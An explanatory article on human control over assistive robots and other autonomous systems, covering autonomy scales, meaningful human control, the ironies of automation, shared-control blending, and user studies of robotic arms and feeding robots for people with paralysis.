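# Human control over assistive robots and other autonomous systems: why deployment meets resistance and how oversight is designed in

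## What it means for a person to stay in control of a machine

Human control over autonomous systems is the principle that a person should keep the power to direct, correct or stop them. An autonomous system is a machine that chooses and carries out at least some actions without a person commanding each one, as a driverless taxi does at every junction. An assistive robot senses, decides and moves to help disabled, ill or older people, or their carers. Many engineers, lawmakers and disabled people support the principle. Its best-known version, "meaningful human control", began in the political debate on autonomous weapons and later spread to cars and hospitals, as Calvert recounts in *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (2025).

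When a robotic arm on a wheelchair feeds someone who cannot lift their own hands, different people may control it. The person eating is in control if the arm waits for their nod before bringing the fork to their mouth. A caregiver with a stop button might be in control instead. So might a remote operator, who either drives the arm through a camera link (teleoperation) or sends only advice and approval while the arm does its own steering (remote assistance). The manufacturer has already fixed the arm's top speed and maximum force, and a regulator may have decided which safeguards it needed before it could be sold. Calvert arranges such people by their distance from the machine. A driver or user acts on it from close by, while designers, regulators and society at large act on it from further away, through decisions made before it is used.

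### Levels of autonomy

Engineers use the term "level of autonomy" for how much of a task (sensing, deciding, acting) a machine does without a person. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) reviewed how people steer underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms from a distance, and set out the classic scale of ten levels, from a person doing everything to a computer doing everything. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) published a revised version, which is reprinted in *Automation in Aviation* (Gawron, 2019). The middle column below paraphrases the revised version, and the right-hand column applies it to the fork.

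| Level | What the computer does | The arm at the table |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help | The user drives every movement with a joystick |
| 2 | Offers all the options | A screen lists every piece of food on the plate |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | The screen shows three pieces within easy reach |
| 4 | Suggests one option | The screen proposes the melon |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | The arm brings the melon after a nod |
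| 6 | Gives the person limited time to veto, then acts | The arm brings the melon unless the user objects within a few seconds |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | The arm brings the melon and announces it |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked | The arm explains its choice on request |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it decides to | The software determines whether the user hears anything |
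| 10 | Decides everything and ignores the person | The fork comes, whatever the user does |

The ten levels apply only to choosing what to do. Parasuraman and colleagues therefore separated four functions that can be automated to different degrees: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and carrying the action out. When a robot arm feeds someone, a camera records the plate and the face, software identifies the food and detects whether the mouth is open, the user or the software chooses the next bite, and motors move the fork. One arm could automate everything except the choice of each bite, which stays at level 2. Another could let the computer choose the bites while the user steers with a joystick. A manufacturer might call both "semi-autonomous", though the user controls different things in each.

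Later scales adapted the idea to particular machines. The carmakers' standard, SAE J3016, runs from level 0, where a human drives, to level 5, where the automation drives under any conditions. Surgical robots have a six-step scale whose top step needs no human supervision. Critics dispute the assumption, found in most of these scales, that each gain in machine autonomy takes an equal amount of control from the person. *Variable Autonomy through Responsible Robotics* (Reinmund, Salvini and colleagues, 2024) gathers several such criticisms, including Ben Shneiderman's proposal to measure human control and machine autonomy on two separate axes, so that a system can score high on both. With the feeding arm, for example, a user who can pick any bite with a word and leave the joint angles to software probably has more say over the meal than one who must steer every centimetre with a joystick.

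### In the loop, on the loop, and sharing the movement

Levels 5 and 6 differ in what the robot does when the user doesn't respond. If a user is coughing and cannot respond, the robot holds the fork back at level 5 but brings it forward at level 6. Moving without a response is a serious matter for someone whose condition makes it slow or tiring to signal.

The line between those levels roughly separates two common arrangements, which Nahavandi (2017) describes in *Trusted Autonomy Between Humans and Robots*. With a human in the loop, the machine works for a while, then stops and waits for a person's command. With a human on the loop, the machine can do the whole task by itself while a person watches and can step in. Nahavandi's example of the first is the Patriot missile system, which selects a target by rules people have set but does not engage it until an operator confirms. The example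 of the second is the Phalanx, a ship's gun for shooting down missiles. It searches, tracks and fires once its crew has activated it, and its supervisor has an abort button.

An abort button is one form of override, a person's power to stop the machine or replace its decision. Stopping the machine gives a person less control than replacing its decision. A user who can stop a feeding robot from serving melon but cannot make it serve bread instead can do little more than refuse its choices.

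*Let Me Take Over* (Methnani, Aler Tubella and colleagues, 2021) describes weaknesses in both arrangements. A person in the loop slows the system down if it needs input at every step, and may lack the information or options to give useful input. A person on the loop has to keep track of the machine and its surroundings, and the arrangement fails if they trust the machine too much and rarely step in, or trust it too little and interfere constantly. Some tasks leave no time for a person to act. For example, a car can be allowed to override its driver when it detects an imminent collision because the driver reacts too slowly.

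In shared control, which many papers call shared autonomy, the person and the machine steer the same movement together. Sheridan and Verplank distinguished it from traded control, where the two take turns. A user shares control of a feeding arm when they push a joystick towards the mouth while software steadies the fork and bends its path, and trades control when they press a button and the arm completes the trip alone. Shared control needs a rule for how much weight to give the person's commands and the machine's, which engineers call arbitration. If the rule is badly chosen, the arm can move one way while the user pushes another. Methnani and colleagues favour variable autonomy, in which the user can take back or hand over some or all of the machine's functions as circumstances change.

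### Why people want a person in control

The reasons for human control are safety, accountability, and the dignity and agency of the person the machine helps. The safety argument is that machines misjudge situations and a person may notice in time. The accountability argument is that someone must answer for harm, and a robot cannot. The third argument is that a person fed by a robot should decide what enters their mouth and when. It also covers the sense of agency, the feeling that one's own actions are causing what happens. A robot arm could guess every wish correctly and still leave its user without that feeling.

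These reasons do not always support giving control to the same party. Safety may be a reason to give it to a caregiver who recognises the signs of choking, or to a faster automatic stop. Accountability is a reason to give it to the manufacturer, who knows the arm's limits and can change its design. Dignity is a reason to give it to the user, even one who chooses slowly or eats things a dietitian would forbid. A caregiver's stop button may make the meal safer but take away some of the independence the arm gave its user. Reinmund and colleagues describe the same conflict in a robot that helps older people with their medicines. A spoken reminder is enough for some, while a person with dementia may need a robot that moves through the house and does more by itself. Too little autonomy in the robot risks missed medication, while too much risks weakening the person's sense of independence, and the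 right amount can change as the illness advances.

People can also be held accountable for a machine they have no real control over. In TU Delft's *Ensuring that humans don't become a machine's moral crumple zone* (2023), an interview, the robotics professor David Abbink warns that designers automate what they can and leave the user to handle whatever the system cannot, so that the user absorbs the blame as a car's crumple zone absorbs an impact. The interview opens with Jeremy Banner, who died in Florida in March 2019 when his Tesla drove under the trailer of a truck that had turned into the road ahead, about ten seconds after he switched on the autopilot. Abbink holds that people can be responsible only where they can realistically intervene. The public seems to judge differently. In simulation studies at Delft, people still held the driver responsible even when they knew this was unreasonable,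 so popular agreement about whom to blame is weak evidence about who was in control.

### Meaningful human control

The most influential attempt to define the right kind of control is Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). They argue that a human presence is not enough, because someone who presses a button by reflex whenever a light comes on is in the loop but controls very little. They then draw on the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who hold that people are morally responsible for an action when the process that led to it responds to reasons and is their own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat the machine as part of that process and derive two conditions that any system under meaningful human control must meet.

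They call one of them tracking. The system must respond to the relevant human reasons, and to the facts on which those reasons bear. Good results so far do not prove this, because the test is what the system would do if things were different. For the feeding arm:

- If the user wanted this bite now, the arm would bring it.
- If the user did not want it, the arm would hold back.

Both statements must hold across a wide range of situations, as reliably as the purpose requires. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven illustrate a failure to meet this requirement with an image classifier that told wolves from huskies without error. When someone examined how it worked, they found that it had learned to detect snow, which was in the background of most of the wolf photographs. A feeding arm that treats every open mouth as a request for food has the same defect, because it will also offer food when the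 user tries to speak.

The tracing condition requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also understand that others may rightly hold them to account for those effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a military case in which nobody meets this condition. The programmers know the weapon's limits but assume that the commanders are responsible for its use, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. The same could happen in a home if the engineer knows that a robotic arm cannot detect a cough but assumes that a caregiver will be watching, while the caregiver is willing to take responsibility but believes that the arm detects coughs.

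On this account, the person in control need not be at the table or even know that a meal is taking place. A system can be under meaningful human control if it follows the reasons of designers or legislators, and an automated car should arguably obey traffic law rather than one driver's own interpretation of it. Changes to the surroundings can also help, such as separate lanes for cars that cannot cope with cyclists. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven expect a robot in health care to respond more readily to signs of distress than a robot in a shop.

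For assistive robots, the difficulty lies in the word "relevant". A robotic arm that kept strictly to a care home's mealtimes, under a manager who understood it and answered for it, could satisfy both conditions while responding little to the person eating. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that meaningful human control is necessary for a good system but does not guarantee one, and that people will disagree about whose reasons count. Their account helps considerably with accountability, but it protects the user's dignity only if somebody has first decided that the user's reasons come before the institution's. Engineers have also found it hard to use in building systems. Abbink said in 2023 that the idea had yet to be turned into practical system design, and Calvert found in 2025 that interpretations of it had diverged.

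### Bainbridge's objection

All of this assumes that a person who is given control can use it. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge doubted that in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which was mainly about chemical plants and similar processes. Designers there automated whatever they could and left the operator to watch the rest and take over in an emergency. The operator thus keeps the tasks that nobody knew how to automate, which tend to be the hard ones.

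An experienced operator moves a process to a new setting with a few smooth actions, whereas a novice overshoots and corrects. Physical skills fade without use, so an expert who has spent years watching a screen may have become a novice again, and will discover this when something has already gone wrong and the job demands more skill than usual. An operator who has to take over suddenly has also had no time to learn what the process is doing. Bainbridge noted that manual operators would come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for this.

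Attention also fails. Laboratory studies had shown that after about half an hour, even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention on a display where very little happens. Making operators write down the readings does not fix this, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they are. And if the company installed the computer because it decides better than the operator, the operator has no sound basis for judging which of its decisions to reject. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". Operators in this position may fall into automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when there is reason to doubt it.

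Later experiments support much of the argument, with some exceptions. In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, 30 people ran a simulated task under various levels of automation, and the automation failed several times. Automating the execution of actions helped them most while the system worked, but made recovery harder when it failed. Results were worse when the person and computer generated options jointly than when either did so alone, so sharing a task is not always safer. The evidence on pilots' skills, which Gawron summarises, is more mixed. Instructors' ratings of 110 professional pilots linked the use of automation to weaker manual flying, but a study of 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator found that their hand-flying skills had held up while their thinking skills had declined. In another simulator study, pilots' minds were off the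 task 21 percent of the time on uneventful flights and 7 percent when the flight departed from plan.

A person being fed by a robot has a stake in every bite and is unlikely to lose attention as a night-shift operator does. But they cannot take over by hand, so an override has to mean a reliable stop, a different choice, or another person stepping in. Bainbridge's objection about attention applies fully to that other person, who may be a caregiver who has watched a thousand uneventful meals or a remote operator with several screens. It also applies to the safety driver in a self-driving car, and it is a problem for any law that relies on a human overseer, such as the European Union's AI Act.

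Bainbridge still saw a role for people. She recommended that a system shut itself down where doing so is simple and cheap. Elsewhere, operators need regular practice, by hand or on a simulator, and machines whose failures are obvious rather than masked until it is too late to correct them. Operators of the most reliable systems may need the most training, because they get so little practice on the job. In *The ironies of ‘human factors’*, however, Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) argue that training, procedures and design can, like automation, enlarge the problem they were meant to solve.

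### Four sources of delay

A robot's failure to spread has at least four possible explanations, and each calls for a different response. Observers often conclude that people do not want the robot, which can be true.

An objection in principle does not depend on how well the machine works. In the weapons debate, the Holy See and others argue that it is wrong to give any machine, however advanced, power over life and death. Someone who thinks that feeding a helpless person is a duty one human owes another takes a similar position on feeding robots.

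Fear of losing control is more open to negotiation. Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where managers had to be present during the night shift, or the operators switched the process back to manual. She linked this to the operators' wish to keep the skill that let them take over, and to the status that skill gave them. People with this fear may accept the same machine if it has a better override, or if they have a say in when it runs.

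Resistance means refusal or delay by users, workers, the public or institutions. Cost and poor performance can also keep an assistive robot out of use, but they are separate problems. The user is often not the one who pays, so a person who wants a robotic arm may go without it because their insurer will not cover it. In other cases the robot does not yet work well enough, because the arm drops the food or needs so much setting up that the caregiver could have finished the meal by hand.

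In practice the four are hard to tell apart. An insurer may cite cost when its main concern is weak evidence that the device helps, and a care worker who calls a robot cold may mostly resent the time it takes to set up. It helps to ask who would still turn the robot down if it were free and worked perfectly, and then who would still refuse it if it also stopped or changed course when the user told it to. Anyone who would still refuse probably objects in principle.

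## Robotic arms for people with paralysis: sharing control of a movement

A robotic arm on a wheelchair can pick up a cup for someone whose own hands cannot, but steering it is slow. The gripper moves in three directions and turns about three axes, while a typical joystick controls only two or three of these motions at a time, so the user has to keep switching modes between moving the gripper and tilting it. A camera and software can do the whole reach instead. In a University of Central Florida study, people who steered by hand were at least as satisfied as those who used the automatic mode, although the engineers had expected disabled users to welcome the automation.

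### The UCF-MANUS study

Kim, Hazlett and colleagues (2010), in *On the Relationship between Autonomy, Performance, and Satisfaction*, recruited ten people with spinal cord injuries in the neck. On average, they were 41 years old and had lived with the injury for almost 17 years. They used power wheelchairs, and most could not pick up any of the study's objects without help. The arm was a MANUS, a commercial Dutch model with six joints. The engineers had added cameras and touch sensors to it.

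Kim and colleagues randomly divided the ten participants into two groups. The manual group directed every movement and turn of the gripper. Kim lists 18 separate buttons for this in *Lessons Learned from A Three-Week Long User Study with post-SCI Patients*. The automatic group clicked on an object in a live camera picture, and the arm moved to it and grasped it on its own. Most participants used a trackball and a large switch, and one, who had very little arm movement, used speech. In weekly sessions of one to two hours over three weeks, both groups fetched six household items, including a juice bottle and a remote control, from a shelf at counter height and another near the floor. An occupational therapist supervised. The arm stood beside the wheelchair because fitting it to each chair would have taken too long.

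Over the three weeks, the automatic group was significantly faster and gave far fewer commands. *How Autonomy Impacts Performance and Satisfaction* (Kim, Knudsen and colleagues, 2012), the journal version of the study, reports that by the end the manual group was about as fast, although automatic control still demanded less effort.

At the end the therapist gave everyone a questionnaire about how the arm affected their competence, adaptability and self-esteem. Scores run from −3 (the worst effect) to +3 (the best). The table gives each group's average, with the standard deviation in brackets.

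| | Automatic | Manual |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | 1.97 (0.60) | 2.18 (0.45) |
| Adaptability | 2.13 (0.81) | 2.70 (0.22) |
| Self-esteem | 1.90 (0.77) | 1.70 (0.29) |
| Mean | 2.00 (0.67) | 2.19 (0.22) |

Kim and colleagues also checked whether people who performed worse were less satisfied. In the automatic group, satisfaction fell as the number of clicks rose (a correlation of −0.90) and tended to fall as the task took longer (−0.70, not statistically significant). In the manual group, the correlations were weaker, at −0.30 and −0.10. They concluded that users forgive their own clumsiness more readily than the machine's.

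That is plausible, but a study of ten people cannot establish it. If the groups were equal, each correlation rests on five people, and one unusual participant could produce or erase it. The manual group's scores also barely varied, which makes any correlation hard to detect. The gap between 2.00 and 2.19 is even weaker evidence. With five people in each group, it is about 0.6 of its standard error, and chance often produces differences that small. Which group scored higher also depends on the question, since self-esteem was higher in the automatic group.

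The result has often been overstated. In the design that Kim and colleagues describe, each person used only one of the two modes, so nobody could compare them. Yet the University of Central Florida announced that most participants preferred manual control and that many disliked the automatic mode because it was "too easy". John Bricout, a social work researcher on the team, explained the finding by the theory of flow, which holds that too little challenge bores people and too much frustrates them. Another possibility is that the manual group enjoyed improving, since its members got markedly better over the three weeks. The group's lower self-esteem scores don't fit either explanation very well.

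Neither group in the study resisted the arm, and both rated its effect on their lives at about two points out of a possible three. Simplicity, affordability and reliability mattered most to the four participants who joined a focus group beforehand. In exit interviews, users said they could benefit from the automation but liked being in charge. The engineers therefore planned a hybrid mode that would be more interactive than a single click and less laborious than 18 buttons.

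### Working out what the user is reaching for

Shared control is one way to build such a hybrid. While the user steers, the software must continually estimate which object they want, plan a path to it, and combine that plan with the user's command.

Suppose a cup and a bottle stand on the table. Before the arm moves, the software gives each a starting probability, perhaps one half. As the user steers, it updates these with Bayes' rule:

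P(cup | movement) = P(movement | cup) × P(cup) ÷ [P(movement | cup) × P(cup) + P(movement | bottle) × P(bottle)]

The difficult term is P(movement | cup), the probability that someone who wanted the cup would move this way. Dragan and Srinivasa (2012), in *Formalizing Assistive Teleoperation*, assume that people steer fairly efficiently. They give each path a score, which can be as simple as its length, and treat the path as exponentially less likely as the score rises. An object therefore becomes less likely to be the target when the user's path would be a detour on the way to it.

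For example, suppose a cup and a bottle both start 40 cm from the gripper. After travelling 20 cm, the gripper is 25 cm from the cup and 35 cm from the bottle. The full path to the cup would be 45 cm, which is 5 cm longer than the direct path, and the full path to the bottle would be 55 cm, which is 15 cm longer. If each extra 10 cm makes a path about 2.7 times less likely, the software calculates a 73 percent probability that the user wants the cup and a 27 percent probability that they want the bottle. If the calculation also includes the fact that this user picks up the bottle twice as often as the cup, the probability for the cup drops to 58 percent.

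A cruder method picks whichever object is nearest to the gripper. Dragan and Srinivasa applied both methods to recordings of eight students steering a robot towards the farther of two objects. The method that used the whole path identified the right object much more of the time, and it still did better after they adjusted for the set-up, which put the nearest-object method at a disadvantage. It still made mistakes when one object stood behind another, because the direct path to the far one passes the near one and a small wobble is enough to make the software choose the far one. Some users also moved one joint at a time, which is a sensible way to break up a difficult job but violates the assumption that people steer efficiently.

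Once the software starts helping, it causes part of the arm's movement. If it treated that movement as evidence of what the user wants, nudging the arm towards the cup would raise its estimate of the probability that the user wants the cup. Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell (2015), in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization*, avoid this loop by counting only the user's commands as evidence.

### Blending the two commands

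Once the software has a goal and a path, it must combine its own command with the user's. The usual formula, which Farhadi, Rabiee and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications*, give in their review of the field, is a weighted sum:

u = (1 − α)·u_user + α·u_robot

Here u is the movement the arm makes, and α is a number between 0 and 1. At 0 the user steers alone, and at 1 the software does.

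Say the user pushes the joystick straight ahead at full speed. Written as forward and leftward movement, this is (1, 0). The software has settled on a cup that stands ahead and to the left, and its command is (0.6, 0.8), which is equally fast but points 53 degrees to the left. With α at 0.5, the arm's movement is

0.5 × (1, 0) + 0.5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, 0.4).

The arm moves forward and somewhat left, 27 degrees from the direction the user pointed and slightly slower than either command specified. If the user wanted the cup and was aiming roughly, the software has improved the aim.

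If the user wanted a bottle straight ahead, the same sum pulls the arm off course. The user can correct this by pushing to the right. A command of (0.6, −0.8) produces (0.6, 0), which is straight ahead but at 60 percent of full speed. The table shows the results for other values of α if the software keeps the wrong goal.

| α | Arm's movement when the user pushes straight ahead | Degrees off the user's course | How the user can make it go straight |
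|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | 0 | Push straight ahead |
| 0.25 | (0.9, 0.2) | 13 | Push 15 degrees to the right |
| 0.5 | (0.8, 0.4) | 27 | Push 53 degrees to the right |
| 0.75 | (0.7, 0.6) | 41 | Impossible |
| 1 | (0.6, 0.8) | 53 | Impossible |

When α passes about 0.56, the user can no longer hold a straight course, because even a full push to the right does not cancel the pull to the left. The user's command still carries 44 percent of the weight at that point, so a system can give a person nearly half the control and still take them somewhere they do not want to go.

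The arm can stop if the user and the software command opposite movements. For example, if the user's command is (1, 0), the software's is (−1, 0) and α is 0.5, the weighted sum is zero. Dragan and Srinivasa prove that the user can escape this by trying a different command, except in contrived cases such as software that cancels whatever the user does.

The software can recover from a wrong guess. When the robot in their experiment set off towards the wrong object, people quickly pushed against it. This lowered the software's confidence in its guess, and the robot went back to following the user. Pushing back therefore works as an override without a separate button. But it depends on a rule that reduces α when the user resists, and on the user being able to push clearly enough for the software to detect it.

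### Deciding how much to help

Dragan and Srinivasa's rule bases α on the software's confidence in its prediction of the goal, so the software helps more when confidence is higher. Their simplest measure of confidence is max(0, 1 − d/D), where d is the distance to the predicted object and D is a cut-off beyond which the software gives no help. With a cut-off of 50 cm, confidence is 0.2 when the gripper is 40 cm away and 0.8 when it is 10 cm away.

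The experimenters tested a timid version, in which the robot helps more as its confidence rises but never takes over completely, and an aggressive version, in which it takes over as soon as its confidence passes a threshold. The eight students steered the robot by moving their bodies in front of a motion tracker, and used both versions on easy and hard grasps. The experimenters told the robot the right object in half of the trials, and in the rest they arranged the table so that it would initially predict the wrong one.

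Trials took about 28 seconds on average, and those with a wrong prediction took 30 seconds longer than those with a right one. The timid version did better whenever the robot was wrong. On hard grasps where the robot was right, the aggressive version was faster for every student. Dragan and Srinivasa calculated that aggressive help saves time overall only if the robot is wrong in fewer than 16 percent of cases. That figure comes from a handful of students in one set-up and would be different for another arm, but it illustrates why users can reasonably give up more control when the robot's predictions are more accurate.

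The students mostly preferred the faster version. When the grasp was easy and the robot's prediction was correct, though, they were divided, and some chose the timid version despite its being slightly slower because they felt more in control. Others followed the robot's movement under aggressive help without realising that it had taken over, so they still felt in control after losing it.

Dragan and Srinivasa use these results to explain why earlier studies disagreed. In Florida, where people seemed happier with manual control, the two modes ended up equally fast. In a simulation by Erkang You and Kris Hauser, where steering by hand was much harder, people preferred to click on the goal and leave the rest to the robot. People may want help in proportion to how much they need it. If so, the Florida result would be specific to fetching juice bottles from a shelf and wouldn't tell us about paralysis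 or robots in general.

### Helping before the goal is clear

Confidence-based blending gives little or no help while the software is unsure, and on a crowded table it may stay unsure until the gripper has almost arrived. Javdani and colleagues designed a method that helps from the start. For each movement the arm could make next, the software works out the cost of finishing the job if the goal were the cup, if it were the bottle, and so on. It then adds these costs together, weighting each by the probability of that object:

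Q(movement) = Σ P(goal) × Q_goal(movement)

The arm makes the movement with the lowest total. If the cup is ahead on the left and the bottle is ahead on the right, moving forward brings the arm closer to both, so it moves forward even when the two are equally likely to be the user's target. A penalty for departing from the user's command keeps the software from ignoring the joystick.

An exact solution would have to account for everything the software might learn later, which is too much to compute. Javdani and colleagues use a shortcut called hindsight optimization, in which the software plans as if it will know the goal for certain at the next step, so the arm never moves just to find out what the user wants. They consider this an advantage because such movements would probably annoy people.

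Ten people with experience in robotics used two joysticks to make the arm pick up a canteen, a block and a cup, with both the new method and Dragan and Srinivasa's blending. The new method was significantly faster and needed significantly less input, and the participants noticed that it was faster. But they felt more in control with blending and tended to prefer it, with an average of 2.9 on a scale where 1 meant blending, 4 meant no preference and 7 meant the new method. One participant, who had become quicker with practice, still disliked the feeling that the arm had its own mind.

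The preference was not statistically significant, so this second small study offers only tentative support for the first. Its clear advantage over the Florida study is that everyone tried both methods. It also suggests a reason for the discontent. Participants who liked the new method let the arm do most of the work and corrected it only when necessary, while those who preferred blending often pushed against it. The software assumed that people steer as if nobody were helping them, but evidently not everyone does. Several participants thought they might have come to like the new method with more practice.

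### Letting users set the amount of help

If people differ this much, a single rule will suit only some of them. Dragan and Srinivasa (2013), in *A Policy Blending Formalism for Shared Control*, concluded that the amount of help should depend on the particular user as well as on the robot's confidence. Gopinath, Jain and Argall (2016), in *Human-in-the-Loop Optimization of Shared Autonomy in Assistive Robotics*, went further and let users set the amount themselves. They argued that nobody can write down everything a user cares about, such as comfort or independence, but that users can choose how much help they want without doing so.

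In their system α still rises with the software's confidence, but three adjustable numbers determine how: the confidence at which help begins, the confidence at which it reaches its maximum, and the maximum itself. Suppose these are 0.2, 0.8 and 0.7. When the software's confidence is 0.5, halfway between the two thresholds, α is half the maximum, or 0.35. If the user asks for "more", the system lowers both thresholds by 0.1 and raises the maximum by 0.1. At the same confidence α is now 0.53, an increase the user feels immediately.

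Seventeen people took part, four of whom had spinal cord injuries. Each used a lightweight assistive arm to reach for and grasp objects on a table in one task, and to scoop from a bowl with a spoon in another. They first tried the arm with no help and with minimum, medium and maximum help. Then they asked for changes until they were satisfied, which took ten minutes on average.

In 7 of the 34 rounds of adjustment, people settled on a setting that was slower than maximum help, and in 14 they chose one that required more switching between joystick modes than maximum help did. They had already tried maximum help, so they knew what they were giving up. This is stronger evidence than the Florida questionnaire that people will trade performance for control, because here they made the trade themselves.

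When participants adjusted the arm again for their second task, however, the injured ones asked for more help on average, while the uninjured ones asked for less and performed worse as a result. Four men are too few to represent everyone with a spinal cord injury, but the difference matters because researchers often test assistive arms on students. An engineer who relied on the uninjured participants would have concluded that users want less help, and would have built an arm that helped the injured participants less than they wanted.

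Gopinath and colleagues also report that injured participants were significantly slower than uninjured ones at every preset level, but that the gap was no longer significant with personal settings. They call the two groups' performance statistically equivalent, but with only four injured participants, it is safer to say that the gap shrank.

Users could change the settings only between tasks, by asking an operator aloud. At home there would be no operator. *Characterization of Assistive Robot Arm Teleoperation (2020)* notes that the help someone needs can vary during a single day with pain or fatigue. It proposes software that detects from the user's steering when to help more, and a pilot study with 20 people, 8 of them with spinal cord injuries, looked for suitable signals. Such software would spare a tired person from having to ask, but it would also give the machine back the decision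 about how much control the person has, unless the user could overrule it.

### Better steering instead of more automation

Some of the demand for automation comes from bad controls. In *Point and Go*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) redesigned the joystick modes and left all the steering to the user. On a standard arm, pushing the stick forward moves the gripper along a fixed axis of the robot's base, whichever way the gripper is facing. With the new modes, the user swings the gripper sideways to point it, then pushes forward to move it in that direction. One mode covers movements that otherwise need two, such as pulling a cupboard door open with a turn of the wrist.

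Eleven people used the arm to move a banana, pour cereal and open a cabinet. The new controls cut the average time from 112 seconds to 77 and the number of mode switches by a third, and people felt more in control. They also did better with the new controls than with a system that had learned simplified movements from data. None of the eleven had a disability and all were under 30, so disabled users might gain more or less. Users in this study gained speed without giving up control, which suggests that comparing automation with a clumsy joystick makes automation look more necessary than it is.

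Small samples and stand-in users are normal in this field. *Shared Control/Autonomy* (Hagenow, Selvaggio and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 195 papers on shared control published between 2020 and 2024. Assistive robotics was the most common application, with 49 papers. Across all applications, 41 papers had fewer than two participants, which usually meant they had no proper user study. The median among the others was ten. By that standard, the Florida study was unusually good, with ten disabled people taking part over three weeks. Methods based on large language models had only begun to appear. Three papers used them, mostly to interpret spoken requests or set high-level tasks.

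### Brain signals and an AI co-pilot

Someone who cannot use a joystick may be able to steer a robotic arm with a brain-computer interface, a device that translates brain activity into commands. The most precise versions need electrodes implanted in the brain. The review *Assistive Technologies for Individuals with a Disability from a Neurological Condition* describes a patient of Collinger and colleagues who was paralysed in all four limbs. After 13 weeks of training, the patient could reach and grasp skilfully with a robotic arm that had seven directions of control. Yet more than two decades after the first demonstrations, implants remain confined to small trials. UCLA Samueli's *AI Co-Pilot Boosts Noninvasive Brain-Computer Interface by Interpreting User Intent* (2025) attributes this to the risk and cost of brain surgery, a separate obstacle from reluctance to use the arm.

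A cap of electrodes on the scalp avoids surgery but picks up a much weaker and noisier signal. The UCLA engineers made up for this with shared control. Their software decodes the intended movement from the cap's signal, while a second AI system, the co-pilot, uses a camera to infer what the user is trying to do and helps guide the movement. Four people tested it, three without motor impairment and one paralysed from the waist down. They moved a cursor to eight targets on a screen and used a robotic arm to move four blocks to set positions on a table.

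All four participants were significantly faster with the co-pilot. The paralysed participant hit cursor targets at 3.9 times his unaided rate, according to the paper's abstract, which Special Education Today quotes. He moved the four blocks in about six and a half minutes with the co-pilot and could not complete the task without it.

The Florida participants could fetch the juice bottle with or without automation, so automation may have taken away some of the satisfaction of doing it themselves. The UCLA participant could not do his task without the co-pilot. That fits the view that people want help in proportion to their need. But he is one person, and someone paralysed from the waist down can normally use their hands, so the same benefit has yet to be shown in the people who most need such an arm.

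Finishing the task is also weak evidence of how much of it he directed. If the co-pilot handles the reaching and grasping, the user may mainly be choosing a block and a destination, much as the Florida group did with a click. A good test would count how often the arm reached for a block the user had not intended and measure how easily the user could stop it. Farhadi and colleagues warn that poor inference leaves people in frustrating conflict with the machine, and that this is worst when the command comes from brain or muscle signals. A joystick user can push back against a wrong guess, but someone wearing a cap has to object through the same noisy channel that carried the original command, so a person who depends heavily on the co-pilot may also find it hardest to overrule.

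A more stable signal would help with that. UC Davis describes a brain-controlled arm from Ganguly's team at the University of California, San Francisco, that decodes intended movements week after week without recalibration. Ganguly is working to make the arm faster and smoother and plans to test it in a home.

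## Feeding robots: who decides each bite

In the United States, 1.8 million people with motor impairments cannot eat without assistance, according to Nanavati, Alves-Oliveira and colleagues in *Design Principles for Robot-Assisted Feeding in Social Contexts*. Most depend on a caregiver, who also decides when to give each bite. A feeding robot could return that decision to the person eating or make it automatically.

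Obi, a commercial tabletop robot, scoops food from one of four bowls and carries the spoon to a point that someone has set by moving the arm there by hand. It does not detect the food or the user's face. ADA, a research robot at the University of Washington, is a six-jointed arm on a power wheelchair, with a camera at the wrist and a force sensor on the fork. It can locate both a piece of melon and a mouth, so its engineers had to choose how much the robot should decide.

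### Four decisions in one bite

*Is More Autonomy Always Better?* (Bhattacharjee, Gordon and colleagues, 2020) divides a bite into four decisions: which food to pick up, whether to pick it up with the fork vertical or tilted, when the fork should approach the face, and whether it should arrive level or at an angle. The feeding robot, ADA, had five modes, which differed in who made these decisions.

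| Decision | Full autonomy | Automatic pick-up | Automatic timing | Automatic delivery | Low autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which food | User, or robot at random | User | User | User | User |
| How to pick it up | Robot | Robot | User | User | User |
| When to approach | Robot | User | Robot | User | User |
| How to deliver it | Robot | User | User | Robot | User |

Even with low autonomy, the robot plans and carries out every movement, so the study compares different amounts of automation and does not include manual control like that in the Florida experiment. One participant, who had a similar arm with no automation, said that getting a single piece of fruit to his mouth with it took about 45 minutes. The average trial with ADA took a minute and a half.

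With automatic timing, the fork approaches when the camera detects an open mouth. Caregivers had told the engineers that they look for this cue. The user controls the timing, with a gesture instead of a button, only if they opened their mouth to ask for food.

Three safeguards applied in every mode. The software treated a tight box around the face as an obstacle, so it would not plan a path for the arm through it. The force limit on the fork was low enough for the arm to stop as soon as it touched anything on the way to the face. An operator sat close by and could halt the robot. All three work without any input from the person eating, who may be safe and still have no say in what happens.

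### Ten people and no clear preference

Bhattacharjee and colleagues recruited ten power wheelchair users aged 28 to 57, most of them with spinal cord injuries. Two had so little neck movement that the robot had to place the food inside their mouths. The robotic arm stood on a tripod next to each person's own wheelchair and served apple, strawberry and cantaloupe.

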